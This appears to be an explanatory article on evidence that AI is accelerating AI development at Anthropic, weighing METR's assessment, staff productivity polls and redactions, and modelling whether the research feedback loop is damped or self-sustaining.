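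The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. The later, unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. They are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic gave when it released Claude Haiku 5.5.

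METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the benefit came from AI assisting human researchers. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part, but concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

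In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave much higher figures, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, a doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition if the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as the company's overall gain.

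METR's estimate may be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The estimate could be too low because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent this within the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

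Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might show others how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

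METR does not seem to have softened its findings to please Anthropic. It said Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR's independence makes its conclusions more credible, though readers still have to take the attribution of the acceleration to AI largely on trust.

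### A speed-up or a self-sustaining loop?

METR's doubling doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is still damped. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while Cunningham and colleagues, like Naam, estimated whether the feedback could keep progress accelerating if staff and compute stopped growing. Anthropic was still adding both during METR's assessment. Even if training compute didn't grow faster, its continued growth could have contributed to the doubling, as could the chips that run experiments and AI researchers.

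A damped loop can double the pace of progress if outside resources keep growing at their old rate. Under that condition, the model of Cunningham and colleagues implies that feedback eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − R), although they don't state this rule. It resembles the rule for Fermi's pile below criticality. An R of 0.5 doubles the pace, and their central value of 0.56 would multiply it by 2.3, so their calculation is compatible with everything METR found.

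But a self-sustaining loop would also pass through a doubling. The next table shows how the pace of software progress would change if AI suddenly began to contribute to research. The assumptions are that λ and β are both 0.6, so r is 1, and that outside research resources triple every year.

| R | Pace after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
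| 0.9 | 1.8 times | 2.9 times | 4.5 times | 10 times |
| 1.05 | 2.0 times | 4.3 times | 10.5 times | infinite after 4.6 years |

After one year, the loops with R at 0.9 and 1.05 have sped up progress by 1.8 and 2.0 times. Both values are inside METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, although only the loop with R at 1.05 sustains itself. The gap is much easier to see after two years, so repeating METR's assessment in late 2027 would reveal more about the loop than a more precise estimate for 2026, as long as the company also disclosed how fast its staff and its various uses of compute had grown. The exact figures depend on λ and β, which nobody has measured well, and R could change in the meantime.

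The evidence therefore supports a real speed-up at Anthropic, probably due largely to AI, but it doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining. The best available calculation puts R below 1, though how far below depends mostly on how much one trusts staff surveys. R was probably rising.

Even a reliable value above 1 would describe only the present, because the strength of each link in the loop can change as AI improves. Predicting the long run requires assuming a law of growth, and many different laws can fit a short record.

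Suppose two perfect measurements, a year apart, showed that the percentage growth rate of capability had doubled while staff and compute stayed constant. If the growth rate then stayed at its new level, growth would be exponential. If it rose by the same amount every year, growth would be super-exponential, but capability would stay finite. If capability A followed dA/dt = b·A^n with a constant n above 1, it would become infinite one year after the second measurement. A third measurement six months after the second could distinguish these three cases, but it couldn't show that n would stay the same at levels of capability no system had reached.
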